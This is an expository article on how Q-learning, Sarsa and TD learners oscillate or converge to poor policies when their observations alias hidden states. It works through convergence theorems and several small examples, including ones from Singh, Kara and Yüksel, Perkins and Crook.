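# Why value-based learners oscillate when their observations omit decision-relevant state

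## Background: learning values from incomplete observations

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to behave by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Many of its best-known algorithms are value-based, meaning they estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. Q-learning, the most widely studied of these algorithms, provably arrives at the right estimates when the program's input contains everything that matters for the decision. That proof no longer applies if the input leaves something out, and the program may then keep switching between ways of behaving forever, because each one looks worse once the program has adopted it.

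### States, actions and value estimates

The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step the environment is in some state s, the learner takes an action a and receives a reward r, and the environment moves to a next state s′. By definition, the state contains everything about the present situation that affects future rewards and transitions, so once the state and action are known, earlier history does not improve predictions of them. A policy is a deterministic or stochastic rule for choosing actions. The learner seeks a policy with a high return, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 1/(1 − γ) = 10.

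Write Q\*(s, a) for the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. A learner that had these numbers would need nothing else, since it could simply take the action with the largest one. Q-learning estimates them from experience. It keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for every pair of state and action, and after each step it moves the entry for the action just taken towards a target:

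Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves. Suppose the entry is 4, the reward is 1, the best estimate in the next state is 5, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, and the entry rises to 4.15.

Sarsa, the other algorithm that matters here, differs in one term. Where Q-learning takes the highest estimate in the next state, Sarsa takes the estimate for the action a′ that the learner actually chooses there:

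Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Sarsa therefore learns the value of its own behaviour, including its exploratory actions. The best action under that behaviour can differ from the best action without exploration. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) gives an example with three states, in which going right leads to a state where one wrong move loses a lot of reward. For a learner that never explores, going right is worth 75.8 and going left 74.9. If the learner picks exploratory actions half the time, going left is worth slightly more, at 58.8 compared with 58.6.

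Both algorithms update an estimate towards a target that contains another estimate, which is called bootstrapping. This lets a learner update before it observes the final outcome, but the estimate in the target may be wrong. The learner can rely less on that estimate by adding up the actual rewards from several steps and estimating only the rest. The parameter λ, from 0 to 1, sets how much the target relies on actual rewards. At λ = 0 the target uses an estimate after a single step, as in the two rules above, and at λ = 1 it contains no estimate.

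The update rule does not specify how the learner picks its actions. If the learner always takes the action with the highest estimate, a few unlucky early samples can make it avoid a good action permanently. The usual remedy is ε-greedy choice, which picks a random action with small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. Softmax, also known as Boltzmann exploration, instead picks action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/T), where the temperature T controls how strongly the estimates affect the choice. The important difference is that a tiny change in the estimates can change ε-greedy behaviour almost completely if it changes which action ranks highest, whereas softmax probabilities shift smoothly. The rule that generates the learner's data, including any exploration, is called its behaviour policy.

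### Why Q-learning converges when the state is visible

Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the table converges to Q\* with probability 1 under fairly mild conditions. Rewards must be bounded, the table must have a separate entry for every pair of state and action, and the learner must try every action in every state infinitely often. The learning rates for each entry must also sum to infinity, while their squares have a finite sum. A rate of 1/n on the nth visit meets both requirements. The steps stay large enough to reach any value but shrink enough for the noise to average out.

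The reason it works lies in the equation that Q\* satisfies:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max_b Q(s′, b)

Here R(s, a) is the average reward, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to s′, and the sum runs over all next states. The right-hand side is the average of Q-learning's target, so on average each update moves an entry slightly towards that value.

This equation has exactly one solution. Suppose the largest difference between matching entries of two tables is d. The maxima of matching rows then differ by at most d, averaging over next states cannot increase that difference, and multiplying by γ shrinks it. Applying the right-hand side to both tables therefore leaves them at most γd apart. If both tables were solutions, this would change neither of them, so d would be at most γd. Since γ is below 1, d must be zero and the tables must be identical.

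The equation does not include the behaviour policy, and R and P are properties of the environment. The learner's behaviour affects how often each entry is updated, but not the value it converges to. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (1996), by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, calls Q-learning "exploration insensitive" for this reason. Watkins and Dayan did not even require the experiences to form a continuous sequence.

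Their proof also makes it fairly easy to see where hidden information would do damage. They imagined writing each experience on a card (state, action, reward, next state) and stacking the cards in order. To take an action, a player goes down the deck looking for cards with the right state and action, flips a biased coin at each to decide whether to use it, collects the reward on the chosen card, and continues from its next state with the cards below. The entries in the Q-learning table are exactly the optimal values of this game, and as the deck grows, the game comes to resemble the real environment. But it does so only if all the cards with the same state and action are samples from the same distribution of rewards and next states. If one state label covers two different situations, the mix of cards under that label depends on how often the learner was in each, which in turn depends on how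 the learner was behaving.

Sarsa needs stronger conditions to converge, even when the state is visible, because its target depends on the learner's own next action. Singh and colleagues proved that it also converges to Q\* if the learner keeps trying every action but becomes greedy in the limit. Decreasing ε as c/n, where n is the number of visits to a state and c is below 1, satisfies both conditions.

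### Perceptual aliasing and the POMDP

Whitehead and Ballard named the problem of missing information "perceptual aliasing" in *Active Perception and Reinforcement Learning* (1990). They were working on a program that learned to rearrange piles of coloured blocks. *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (Whitehead and Ballard, 1991) describes the program's input at greater length. The program did not receive a full description of the pile. It had two movable markers, and its input was 20 bits, mostly about the two marked objects. Two quite different piles could produce the same 20 bits, and a single pile could produce different bits depending on where the markers were. Aliasing is harmful when two or more states that call for different actions or predictions produce the same observation, and the term now usually refers to this case.

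Whitehead and Ballard illustrated the problem with a row of eight states, a reward of 5,000 for entering the last one (the goal), and a discount factor of 0.8. Moving right is the best action in every state, but the learner cannot tell the third state from the sixth. The third is five steps from the goal and worth 2,048, while the sixth is two steps away and worth 4,000. The learner has a single estimate for both states, which falls between the two values.

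From the fourth state, the learner can move ahead to the fifth or back to the third. The fifth leads into the sixth, so under one-step Q-learning its estimate is 0.8 times the merged estimate. The third carries the merged estimate in full, so going back looks better. The learner therefore abandons the optimal policy even if it starts with it, and it rarely visits the sixth state. The merged estimate then falls, and going back becomes less attractive until the learner reaches the sixth state more often again. In the words of the article, the system "oscillates from policy to policy". The best action is the same in the two confused states, but the difference in their values is enough to cause the oscillation.

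Whitehead and Ballard's own remedy let the program look around before acting and lowered the value of any view of the scene that it had overestimated. This relied on the world being deterministic. According to Kaelbling and colleagues, in 1992 Chrisman instead adapted a standard method for fitting hidden Markov models (statistical models of an unseen process behind visible signals) so that a learner could model the states missing from its observations.

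The general framework for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives a formulation that suits this subject. The environment is an ordinary MDP, with well-defined states, transitions and rewards, but the learner receives only an observation X, which occurs with a fixed probability P(X | s) when the state is s, whatever the policy. A learner that received s instead of X would be back in the setting of the convergence theorem. A memoryless policy picks actions from the current observation alone.

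Kaelbling and colleagues wrote in their survey that running Q-learning on observations as if they were states does little harm when departures from the Markov assumption are small, but that simple environments can be constructed in which Q-learning oscillates. For the latter point they cited work by Chrisman and Littman from 1993. Their own example was a robot that leaves an office to find a printer and may arrive in either of two stretches of hallway that look the same, where the printer lies in opposite directions.

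Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan proved that Q-learning on a POMDP does converge if the behaviour policy stays fixed, though to values that depend on that policy. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025), in *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs*, extended the analysis to learners that carry an internal summary of the past and use regularisation, a term that rewards varied behaviour. There too, the limit depends on the behaviour policy. *Commit to the Bit* (2026) proves convergence for memoryless Q-learning, where hidden state makes the errors in successive updates correlated, so the classical proofs do not apply. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (2026), Q-learning still has no general guarantee once a linear function replaces the table. Oscillation arises when the behaviour policy is not fixed because the learner acts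 on its own changing estimates.

### A two-state task

The smallest useful example, from Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, has two states, two actions and a single observation, so the learner cannot tell the states apart. R is a positive reward.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| First state | pays +R, moves to the second state | pays −R, stays in the first state |
| Second state | pays −R, stays in the second state | pays +R, moves to the first state |

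Action A always leaves the learner in the second state, where A earns a low reward, and action B always leaves it in the first, where B earns a low reward. If the learner could see the state, it could take A in the first state and B in the second, collecting +R at every step for a return of R/(1 − γ). With only one observation, the table has just two values, Q(A) and Q(B), and an ε-greedy learner that follows the larger one never settles. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan designed the task to make a different point, that confusing just two states can reduce a learner's return by an arbitrarily large amount, since R can be arbitrarily large.

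### Divergence, chattering and settling in the wrong place

"Q-learning fails to converge" can mean more than one thing, and it is easy to take evidence of one failure for evidence of another.

Estimates diverge when they grow without limit. Kaelbling and colleagues describe small examples by Boyan and Moore (1995) in which this happens because the learner replaces the table with a function that generalises from one state to others. The estimates cannot diverge in the two-state task. Rewards there are at most R in size, so if both estimates start between −R/(1 − γ) and R/(1 − γ), every target is also in that range. Each update moves an estimate part of the way towards its target, so the estimates stay in the range.

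The greedy policy can still switch endlessly while the estimates stay bounded, which is called chattering. In *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, Young and Sutton (2020) trace this observation to Gordon, who found in 1996 that Sarsa with ε-greedy action selection can oscillate indefinitely and showed in 2001 that its estimates stay within a bounded region.

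The learner may also settle on a poor policy. Young and Sutton built a pair of examples that shows how close this is to chattering. Each begins with a choice between a left path and a right path, with two further states on each. The right path gives rewards of −1 and then +3, a total of 2. The left path gives −1 and then +1, a total of 0. The learner can tell the paths apart when it chooses, but it must use one value estimate for both the first state on the left and the last on the right, and another for both the first on the right and the last on the left. The algorithm alternates between fitting these estimates to the states that its current policy visits and switching to the path whose first state has the higher estimated value.

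If the policy starts on the left, the first state there is worth 0 and the last is worth 1. The first state on the right inherits the value of 1, which looks better than 0, so the policy switches to the right. There, the first state is worth 2 and the last is worth 3. The first state on the left now inherits the value of 3, so the policy switches back, and the cycle repeats forever.

If the two rewards on the left path are swapped, so that +1 comes before −1, the total is still 0. A learner on the right path still values the left path at 3 and the right at 2, so it moves left. Once there, it values the first state on the left at 0 and the last at −1. The −1 carries over to the right path, so the learner stays on the left. From any starting policy, it immediately converges to a stable policy of taking the worse path, even though its value estimates for the states it visits are exactly correct.

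## What a value estimate means when several states look the same

When several states share an observation (perceptual aliasing), value estimates still converge if the behaviour policy stays fixed, so aliasing alone does not cause oscillation. Each estimate converges to a kind of weighted average over the hidden states, and the weights depend on how the learner behaves.

### Occupancy weights

A state has a definite value under a given policy whether or not the learner can recognise it. Singh and colleagues used this fact in 1994 to define the value of an observation. Suppose the learner follows one memoryless policy for a very long time, and let d(s) be the fraction of time the environment spends in state s. They assumed that the environment is ergodic under every such policy, which means roughly that these fractions settle down and do not depend on the starting state. Bayes' rule then gives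 the long-run probability that the hidden state is s when the observation is X:

w(s | X) = P(X | s) d(s) / Σ P(X | s′) d(s′)

The sum runs over all states s′. These probabilities are the occupancy weights. P(X | s) is a property of the environment, but d(s) also depends on the policy. The value of the observation is the weighted average of the state values:

V(X) = Σ w(s | X) V(s)

If the state behind an observation is worth 10 a quarter of the time and 2 the rest of the time, the observation is worth 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4. The learner cannot calculate this directly because it never observes the state. It has to estimate the value from rewards and later observations, and the usual algorithms do not always arrive at 4.

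### The two convergence theorems

The simpler of the two theorems concerns TD(0), an algorithm that estimates the value of a fixed policy without trying to improve it. After each step it moves the estimate for the current observation towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next observation:

V(X) ← V(X) + α [ r + γ V(X′) − V(X) ]

Singh and colleagues proved that these estimates converge with probability 1 to the solution of

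V(X) = Σ w(s | X) [ R(s) + γ Σ P(X′ | s) V(X′) ]

Here R(s) is the average reward in state s under the policy, and P(X′ | s) is the probability that the next observation after state s is X′.

The theorem for Q-learning has the same form. The behaviour policy must be fixed and must give every action a positive probability. The learning rates must satisfy the usual conditions and also never increase. The table then converges with probability 1 to the solution of

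Q(X, a) = Σ w(s | X) [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(X′ | s, a) max_b Q(X′, b) ]

The expression in square brackets is the average target when the hidden state is s and the learner takes action a. R(s, a) is the average reward for doing so. P(X′ | s, a) is the probability that the next observation is X′, which one gets by adding up the probabilities of all the next states that could produce X′. Both are properties of the environment. The term max_b Q(X′, b) is the highest estimate at the next observation, and it is the same number whichever state produced that observation. Finally, the outer sum averages the bracket over the hidden states behind X, each according to its occupancy weight. (Singh and colleagues wrote the weight as depending on the action too. Under a memoryless policy, the choice of action depends only on X, so knowing the action gives no further information about s.)

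The proof starts with a version of Q-learning that collects its changes over a batch of steps before applying them. If the batch is long enough, the share of visits to X that occur in state s is very likely to be close to w(s | X), so the average change is close to what the equation prescribes. The rest of the argument is much the same as when the state is visible, because the weights are fixed probabilities. An earlier result shows that updating after every step instead of every batch makes no difference in the limit.

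The equation is that of an ordinary MDP with observations in place of states, and its rewards and transition probabilities are averages over the hidden states. Q-learning finds the optimal values of this averaged MDP, but it differs from the real environment, and its averages depend partly on what the learner does.

### How the behaviour policy changes the answer

When the state is visible, each observation corresponds to one state, which has a weight of 1 under any policy, so the behaviour policy drops out of the equation. Singh and colleagues wrote that no algorithm for POMDPs can keep this advantage.

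*Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (Kara and Yüksel, 2023) gives a small example in which the dependence is easy to calculate. A machine is either working or broken. At each step, the learner observes which and decides whether to repair it. The learner cannot observe a disturbance that also affects the machine. When the disturbance is present, the machine will be broken at the next step whatever the learner does. Otherwise, a working machine keeps working and a repair always succeeds. From one step to the next, the disturbance persists with probability 0.6 if present and appears with probability 0.1 if absent, so in the long run it is absent 80% of the time.

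Kara and Yüksel let the learner repair at random half the time. In the averaged MDP for this policy, repairing a broken machine works about 53% of the time, because the disturbance is absent that often when the machine is broken. They ran Q-learning on the real machine and on a simulation of the averaged MDP, and the estimates converged to the same values.

The 53% depends on how often the learner repairs the machine. Suppose it repairs a broken machine almost every time. If the machine is still broken after a repair, the disturbance must have been present at the last step, and the chance that it has since gone is only 40%. A learner that hardly ever repairs will leave the machine broken long after the disturbance has passed, so its repairs succeed almost 80% of the time. In general, if the learner repairs a broken machine with probability q, the success rate is 0.8/(1 + q), so repairing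 appears less effective the more often the learner does it.

Different weights can also lead to different policies. In *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024) ran Q-learning on a task with six states, two observations and two actions, using three fixed behaviour policies. They measured the return of the greedy policy each run produced.

| Chance of taking action 0 (first observation, second observation) | Return of the greedy policy learned |
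|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1.064 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 2.633 |

One behaviour policy led to a policy with a return of 2.633, the best that any deterministic memoryless policy can achieve on this task, while another led to a policy with a return of zero. Convergence means only that the estimates stop changing, so it does not guarantee a good policy. Singh and colleagues had conjectured in 1994 that Q-learning would not generally find the best deterministic memoryless policy.

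Some kinds of aliasing do not cause the problem. Suppose that, for every observation, each action has the same optimal value in all the states behind it. With those values in the Q-learning equation, the bracket is the same for every hidden state, so its average does not depend on the weights. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves convergence under a condition of this kind, which it calls state-uniformity and under which the behaviour policy does not directly affect the result. The condition is stricter than requiring the states to share a best action. In Whitehead and Ballard's row of eight states, moving right was best in both of the confused states, but the states had different values.

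### Sutton's six-state example

The occupancy weights explain the error at an aliased observation, and bootstrapping can then spread that error to observations that are not aliased. Singh and colleagues illustrated this with an example they credited to Richard Sutton, who introduced TD learning.

The example has six states, five observations and no actions to choose. Observation 1 leads to observation 2 or observation 3 with equal probability, and both lead to observation 4 with no reward. Observation 4 covers two states, 4a and 4b. Observation 2 always leads to 4a, and observation 3 always leads to 4b. The move to observation 5 gives a reward of 2 from 4a and 0 from 4b.

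Suppose that the episode ends at observation 5 and that γ is 0.9. The true value of observation 2 is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the true value of observation 3 is 0. TD(0) reaches different values:

| Observation | True value | TD(0) estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

The environment is in 4a on half of the visits to observation 4 and in 4b on the other half, so the estimate there converges to 1, which is correct under the definition above. The targets for observations 2 and 3 both consist of no immediate reward plus 0.9 times the estimate for observation 4. Both estimates therefore converge to 0.9, although observation 2 reliably leads to a reward and observation 3 never does.

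The learner can tell observations 2 and 3 apart, and more data would not help it. The target replaces the rest of the episode with a single estimate for observation 4, which discards the information about which of the two came before it. According to Singh and colleagues, any algorithm that uses one-step targets this way will give the two observations the same value. Q-learning has the same weakness.

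If the learner could choose between observations 2 and 3 and went to 2 on 90% of its visits, the environment would be in 4a more often, and the estimate for observation 4 would rise to 1.8. The estimates for observations 2 and 3 would both rise to 1.62. Those two estimates would move together under any behaviour policy, so the learner would never learn to prefer the rewarded path, and aliasing would produce a stable error here without oscillation.

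### Windows of past observations and other inputs

Singh and colleagues proved convergence for learners that use only the current observation. In *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs and Near Optimality*, Kara and Yüksel (2021) worked out what decision problem the limit solves when the learner remembers a fixed number of recent steps, which Singh and colleagues had not done. The learner's table has an entry for each combination of the last N + 1 observations, the last N actions and the next action. With N = 0, this is memoryless Q-learning.

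Their theorem requires a fixed exploration policy under which the hidden state settles into a unique long-run distribution and every combination in the table occurs infinitely often. The simplest suitable policy picks each action with a fixed positive probability regardless of what the learner has observed, but the theorem also allows policies whose probabilities depend on the latest observation.

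The theorem also requires a learning rate of roughly 1/n on the nth visit to an entry, so that every visit counts equally. Kara and Yüksel show what can go wrong otherwise with an example in which the hidden state alternates between two values and the learning rate is zero at every second step. The learner then updates its estimates in only one of the two states. The estimates may still converge, but they don't reflect the other state, which the environment is in half the time. Sinha and colleagues later proved convergence under the standard conditions on learning rates, with somewhat different assumptions about the process.

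Kara and Yüksel described the limit using the belief state, the probability distribution over hidden states given all past observations and actions. A learner that could track the belief state would face an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs. The finite-window learner converges to the optimal solution of an approximate version of this MDP. At each step, the approximation leaves out everything before the window and assumes that the hidden state N steps ago, when the window begins, followed the long-run distribution under the exploration policy. It then updates this distribution by Bayes' rule, using the observations and actions in the window.

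With N = 0, the only update is for the current observation, which gives exactly the occupancy weights. A longer window gives the learner more evidence about the present state, but the starting distribution still depends on the behaviour policy. Kara and Yüksel also bound the resulting loss, which shrinks as the window grows if the influence of the starting distribution fades quickly enough.

Even with perfect sensors, a learner can lose information when a programmer divides a large set of states into bins and gives each bin one set of estimates. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) points out that Q-learning with such bins is equivalent to memoryless Q-learning on a POMDP whose observation is the bin number. Kara and Yüksel, in *Convergence and Near Optimality of Q-Learning with Finite Memory*, used this equivalence to analyse Q-learning on continuous states that the learner rounds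 to a finite set.

Their 2023 theorem does not require the input to come from a POMDP. Every pair of input and action must keep recurring, and for each pair, the average reward and the frequencies of the inputs that follow must converge. Q-learning, again with a learning rate of about 1/n, then converges to the optimal values of the MDP whose rewards and transition probabilities are these long-run averages. The process that generates the inputs can be much more complicated than this MDP.

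Other work extends the result to different learners. *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning* (2023) covers learners that compress the past into a continually updated internal state, and does not assume that this state has reached its long-run distribution. *Adaptive Agent Design* (2026) proves convergence for soft Q-learning, which replaces the maximum with a smooth substitute. It allows the internal state to have any kind of memory.

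*Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* proves that TD(0) still converges under suitable ergodicity conditions when a linear function replaces the table. Q-learning converges only in special cases, such as when the function sorts inputs into bins, which amounts to using a table.

### When the learner acts on its own estimates

Convergence proofs for Q-learning with hidden state generally assume that the behaviour policy stays fixed as the estimates change. This is realistic if the learner trains on data from a separate exploration policy. But an ε-greedy learner usually generates its own data, and its behaviour changes whenever a different action gets the highest estimate. Sinha and colleagues note that their proof requires the behaviour policy to produce a settled long-run distribution, and that ε-greedy Q-learning and Sarsa do not meet this condition.

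The Q-learning equation still has exactly one solution for each behaviour policy. But the learner can settle only if that solution produces the behaviour that generated its weights. Estimates with this property are a fixed point of the whole process, and the convergence theorems do not guarantee that an ε-greedy learner has one.

In Kara and Yüksel's version of the machine example, a broken machine costs 1.5 per step, a repair costs 1, and the discount factor is 0.7. With these values, repairing a broken machine is the better action in the averaged MDP for every value of q. An ε-greedy learner can therefore settle on repairing, even though its value estimates depend on its behaviour.

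Now raise the cost of a repair to 1.5 and leave everything else unchanged. Suppose the learner takes the action it currently prefers 90% of the time and the other action 10% of the time. The same equation gives these long-run costs for a broken machine, where lower is better:

| Current behaviour when the machine is broken | Success rate of repairs | Estimated cost of repairing | Estimated cost of not repairing |
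|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs 90% of the time | 42% | 5.31 | 5.00 |
| Repairs 10% of the time | 73% | 4.21 | 4.45 |

If the learner usually repairs the machine, its value estimates shift towards favouring no repair, and once it usually leaves the machine broken, they shift towards favouring repair.

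## How the oscillation arises, in worked examples

An ε-greedy learner cannot settle in the repair example with the higher repair cost, because whichever action it adopts loses its lead. The tasks below are small enough to work out every estimate by hand. Each offers two actions, and ε stands for the probability of taking the one with the lower estimate. (A learner that picks at random between the two actions with probability 2ε behaves in the same way.)

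### The two-state task

In the two-state task from Singh and colleagues, action A always takes the learner to the second state, where A gives a reward of −R and B gives +R. Action B always takes it to the first state, where the rewards are reversed.

Suppose the learner currently favours A and takes it with probability 1 − ε. The state depends only on the last action, so the learner is in the second state with probability 1 − ε and in the first with probability ε. These are the occupancy weights, and they give the average reward for each action:

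A: ε × R + (1 − ε) × (−R) = −(1 − 2ε)R

B: ε × (−R) + (1 − ε) × R = (1 − 2ε)R

Q-learning adds the discounted value of the next observation to each average. There is only one observation, so it adds the same amount to both, and the amount cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other:

Q(B) − Q(A) = 2(1 − 2ε)R

For any ε below one half, the estimates therefore move towards values that are higher for B. The discount factor does not affect the gap between the two actions' values. Sarsa produces the same gap, because the value it adds for the next step is also the same for both actions.

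With R = 1, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the average rewards are −0.8 for A and 0.8 for B. The estimate for B moves toward 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8, and the estimate for A moves toward −0.8 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.4. An estimate of 8 assumes a reward of 0.8 at every step forever. To earn that, the learner would have to keep taking B while staying mostly in the second state, but B moves it to the first. The average of 0.8 is accurate for B's rewards so far, but it poorly predicts B's rewards once the learner takes B regularly.

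The estimates never reach 8 and 6.4. As soon as B's estimate overtakes A's, the learner takes B with probability 1 − ε and spends most of its time in the first state. The average rewards for A and B then swap, so A's estimate moves toward a value 2(1 − 2ε)R above B's. The learner switches back when A's estimate overtakes B's.

The process can start without exploration. The table shows a learner that always takes the action with the higher estimate and has a learning rate of 0.1. The learner starts in the second state, with estimates of 0.06 for A and 0 for B.

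| Step | State | Action | Reward | Q(A) afterwards | Q(B) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Second | A | −1 | −0.041 | 0 |
| 2 | Second | B | +1 | −0.041 | 0.100 |
| 3 | First | B | −1 | −0.041 | −0.001 |
| 4 | First | B | −1 | −0.041 | −0.101 |
| 5 | First | A | +1 | 0.060 | −0.101 |
| 6 | Second | A | −1 | −0.041 | −0.101 |
| 7 | Second | A | −1 | −0.140 | −0.101 |

After step 7, B has the higher estimate again. Every switch earns +1, and every repetition earns −1.

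### A task in which one action is simply better

A learner can oscillate even when one of its actions is plainly the best, so oscillation does not require a task like the two-state one, where repeating either action is a bad policy.

*Action Value Based Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (Perkins, 2001) gives a short episodic task of this kind. The learner makes its only choice at the start, where it can tell exactly which state it is in. Action 0 leads to a middle state and then to an end state with a reward of +1. Action 1 leads straight to a different end state with a reward of −1. The two end states look the same to the learner, but it has no decision to make in either.

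If the learner mostly takes action 0, the end observation gives a reward of +1 with probability 1 − ε and −1 with probability ε, so the learner's value estimate for that observation converges to 1 − 2ε. One-step Q-learning computes the estimates for both actions from this value. Action 1 reaches the end after one step, so its estimate is γ(1 − 2ε). Action 0 takes two steps, so its estimate is γ²(1 − 2ε), which is smaller. Because the good and bad endings share one observation, the two estimates differ only in how soon each action reaches the end.

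Once the learner mostly takes action 1, the end observation is worth −(1 − 2ε). Reaching it later is now better, so action 0 looks better. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the estimates for actions 0 and 1 are 0.648 and 0.72 when the learner mostly takes action 0, and −0.648 and −0.72 when it mostly takes action 1. The actual discounted returns are 0.81 for action 0 and −0.9 for action 1, whichever action the learner usually takes.

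Perkins's argument also applies to Sarsa, which makes the same updates as Q-learning on this task. It does not depend on the details of ε-greedy choice, because neither action can remain the favourite if the learner always takes the favourite more often but never stops trying the alternative.

Perkins and Pendrith (2002), in *On the Existence of Fixed Points for Q-Learning and Sarsa*, used a version that runs in a loop. Both end states lead back to the start, and action 1 pays an immediate 0.1. Crook (2006), in *Learning in a State of Confusion*, worked through this loop for the full range of ε. The estimates that Q-learning approaches satisfy four equations:

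Q(start, 0) = γ Q(middle)

Q(middle) = γ Q(end)

Q(start, 1) = 0.1 + γ Q(end)

Q(end) = p₀ − p₁ + γ max[Q(start, 0), Q(start, 1)]

Here p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of taking actions 0 and 1 at the start. They appear in the last equation because the final reward depends on the earlier action.

Take γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, and suppose the learner mostly takes action 0, so that p₀ − p₁ = 0.98. Guess that action 1 will have the higher estimate. The last equation becomes

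Q(end) = 0.98 + 0.9 × [0.1 + 0.9 Q(end)] = 1.07 + 0.81 Q(end)

which gives Q(end) = 1.07/0.19 = 5.632. The estimate for action 0 is then 0.81 × 5.632 = 4.56, and the estimate for action 1 is 0.1 + 0.9 × 5.632 = 5.17, so the guess was right.

If the learner mostly takes action 1, p₀ − p₁ is −0.98. Guessing that action 0 will have the higher estimate gives

Q(end) = −0.98 + 0.9 × 0.81 Q(end) = −0.98 + 0.729 Q(end)

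and Q(end) = −0.98/0.271 = −3.616. The estimate for action 0 is −2.93 and the estimate for action 1 is −3.15, so this guess was right as well.

| Current behaviour | Estimate for action 0 | Estimate for action 1 | Action that looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 0, 99% of the time | 4.56 | 5.17 | 1 |
| Action 1, 99% of the time | −2.93 | −3.15 | 0 |

The equations also show where the ranking changes. Action 1 looks better when 0.1 + 0.9 Q(end) is greater than 0.81 Q(end), which means whenever Q(end) is above −0.1/0.09, or about −1.11. A learner that mostly takes action 0 always keeps Q(end) above that level, so it can never settle on action 0. A learner that mostly takes action 1 pushes Q(end) below it, but only if it is consistent enough. At the crossing point,

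p₀ − p₁ = 0.271 × (−1.11) = −0.301

This corresponds to an ε of about 0.349. Above that value, the good endings the learner reaches by exploring the other action keep Q(end) above −1.11, and mostly taking action 1 becomes stable. Heavy exploration therefore stops the oscillation here by letting the learner settle on the worse action.

Action 1 is much worse than action 0. A learner that always takes action 0 earns 1 every third step, for a return of 0.81/(1 − 0.729) = 2.99 from the start. One that always takes action 1 gets a return of (0.1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.81) = −4.21. The start is fully visible and is the only state with a choice, so even a learner that could see every state would do no better than always taking action 0. The best policy is deterministic and memoryless, and the learner can represent it. Oscillation is therefore not evidence that a task needs a random policy, or that the missing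 information would improve the best achievable return.

Crook also built a variant in which the reward never depends on anything hidden. The two aliased states give no reward and lead to two further states that the learner can tell apart, one with a reward of +1 and the other −1. The learner's past choices now affect the transition probabilities out of the aliased observation instead of its average reward. The same contradiction appears, and a policy that mostly takes action 1 becomes stable once ε is above about 0.29. A dependence on past choices in either the rewards or the transitions of the averaged MDP is therefore enough to cause the oscillation.

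### A task in which complete returns do not help

The loop depends on bootstrapping. If the learner instead recorded the total reward that followed each choice at the start, it would soon find that action 0 is better, as Perkins pointed out about the episodic version. A higher λ makes the learner rely less on its own estimates, but Perkins constructed a second example to refute the conjecture, made by Pendrith and others, that the learner would always settle if λ were close enough to 1.

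In this example, each episode consists of two choices between actions 0 and 1. The first choice leads to one of two states, and the second ends the episode and gives the only reward. All three states look the same to the learner, so it has one estimate for each action and uses the same estimates for both choices. Perkins's proof works for any payoffs, such as those below, in which choosing two different actions is worth more than choosing the same action twice.

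| Actions taken | Payoff |
|---|---|
| 0, then 0 | 0 |
| 0, then 1 | 1 |
| 1, then 0 | 1 |
| 1, then 1 | 0.5 |

There are two deterministic memoryless policies. Always taking action 0 earns 0, and always taking action 1 earns 0.5.

With λ = 1, a learner's targets are the actual payoffs. If it mostly takes action 0, nearly all its experience of that action comes from episodes in which it takes action 0 twice and earns nothing, so its estimate for action 0 is near 0. When it explores, it usually takes each action once and earns 1, so its estimate for action 1 is near 1. The learner then switches to action 1. Now it usually takes action 1 twice and earns 0.5, but when it explores action 0, it usually takes each action once and earns 1. Action 0 now looks better, so the learner switches back.

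These averages contain only real payoffs, undistorted by discounting. The error arises because the learner tries the alternative for one choice at a time, while adopting it changes both choices. The estimate for action 1 reflects the value of deviating once from action 0, but the learner treats it as the value of taking action 1 every time.

Perkins derived exact formulas for the point at which the average updates cancel. Let p be the probability of taking action 0 and q = 1 − p the probability of taking action 1. With these payoffs, the formulas become

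Q(0) = q[(1 − λ)Q(1) + λ + 1] / (p + 2q)

Q(1) = {0.5q + p[1 + (1 − λ)Q(0) + λ]} / (q + 2p)

(These are for replacing traces, in which an action that occurs twice in an episode gets credit as if it had occurred once. Perkins showed that the argument also works for accumulating traces, where credit adds up.) For ε = 0.1, they give the following estimates:

| Current behaviour | λ | Estimate for action 0 | Estimate for action 1 |
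|---|---|---|---|
| Action 0, 90% of the time | 0 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Action 0, 90% of the time | 1 | 0.18 | 0.97 |
| Action 1, 90% of the time | 0 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Action 1, 90% of the time | 1 | 0.95 | 0.59 |

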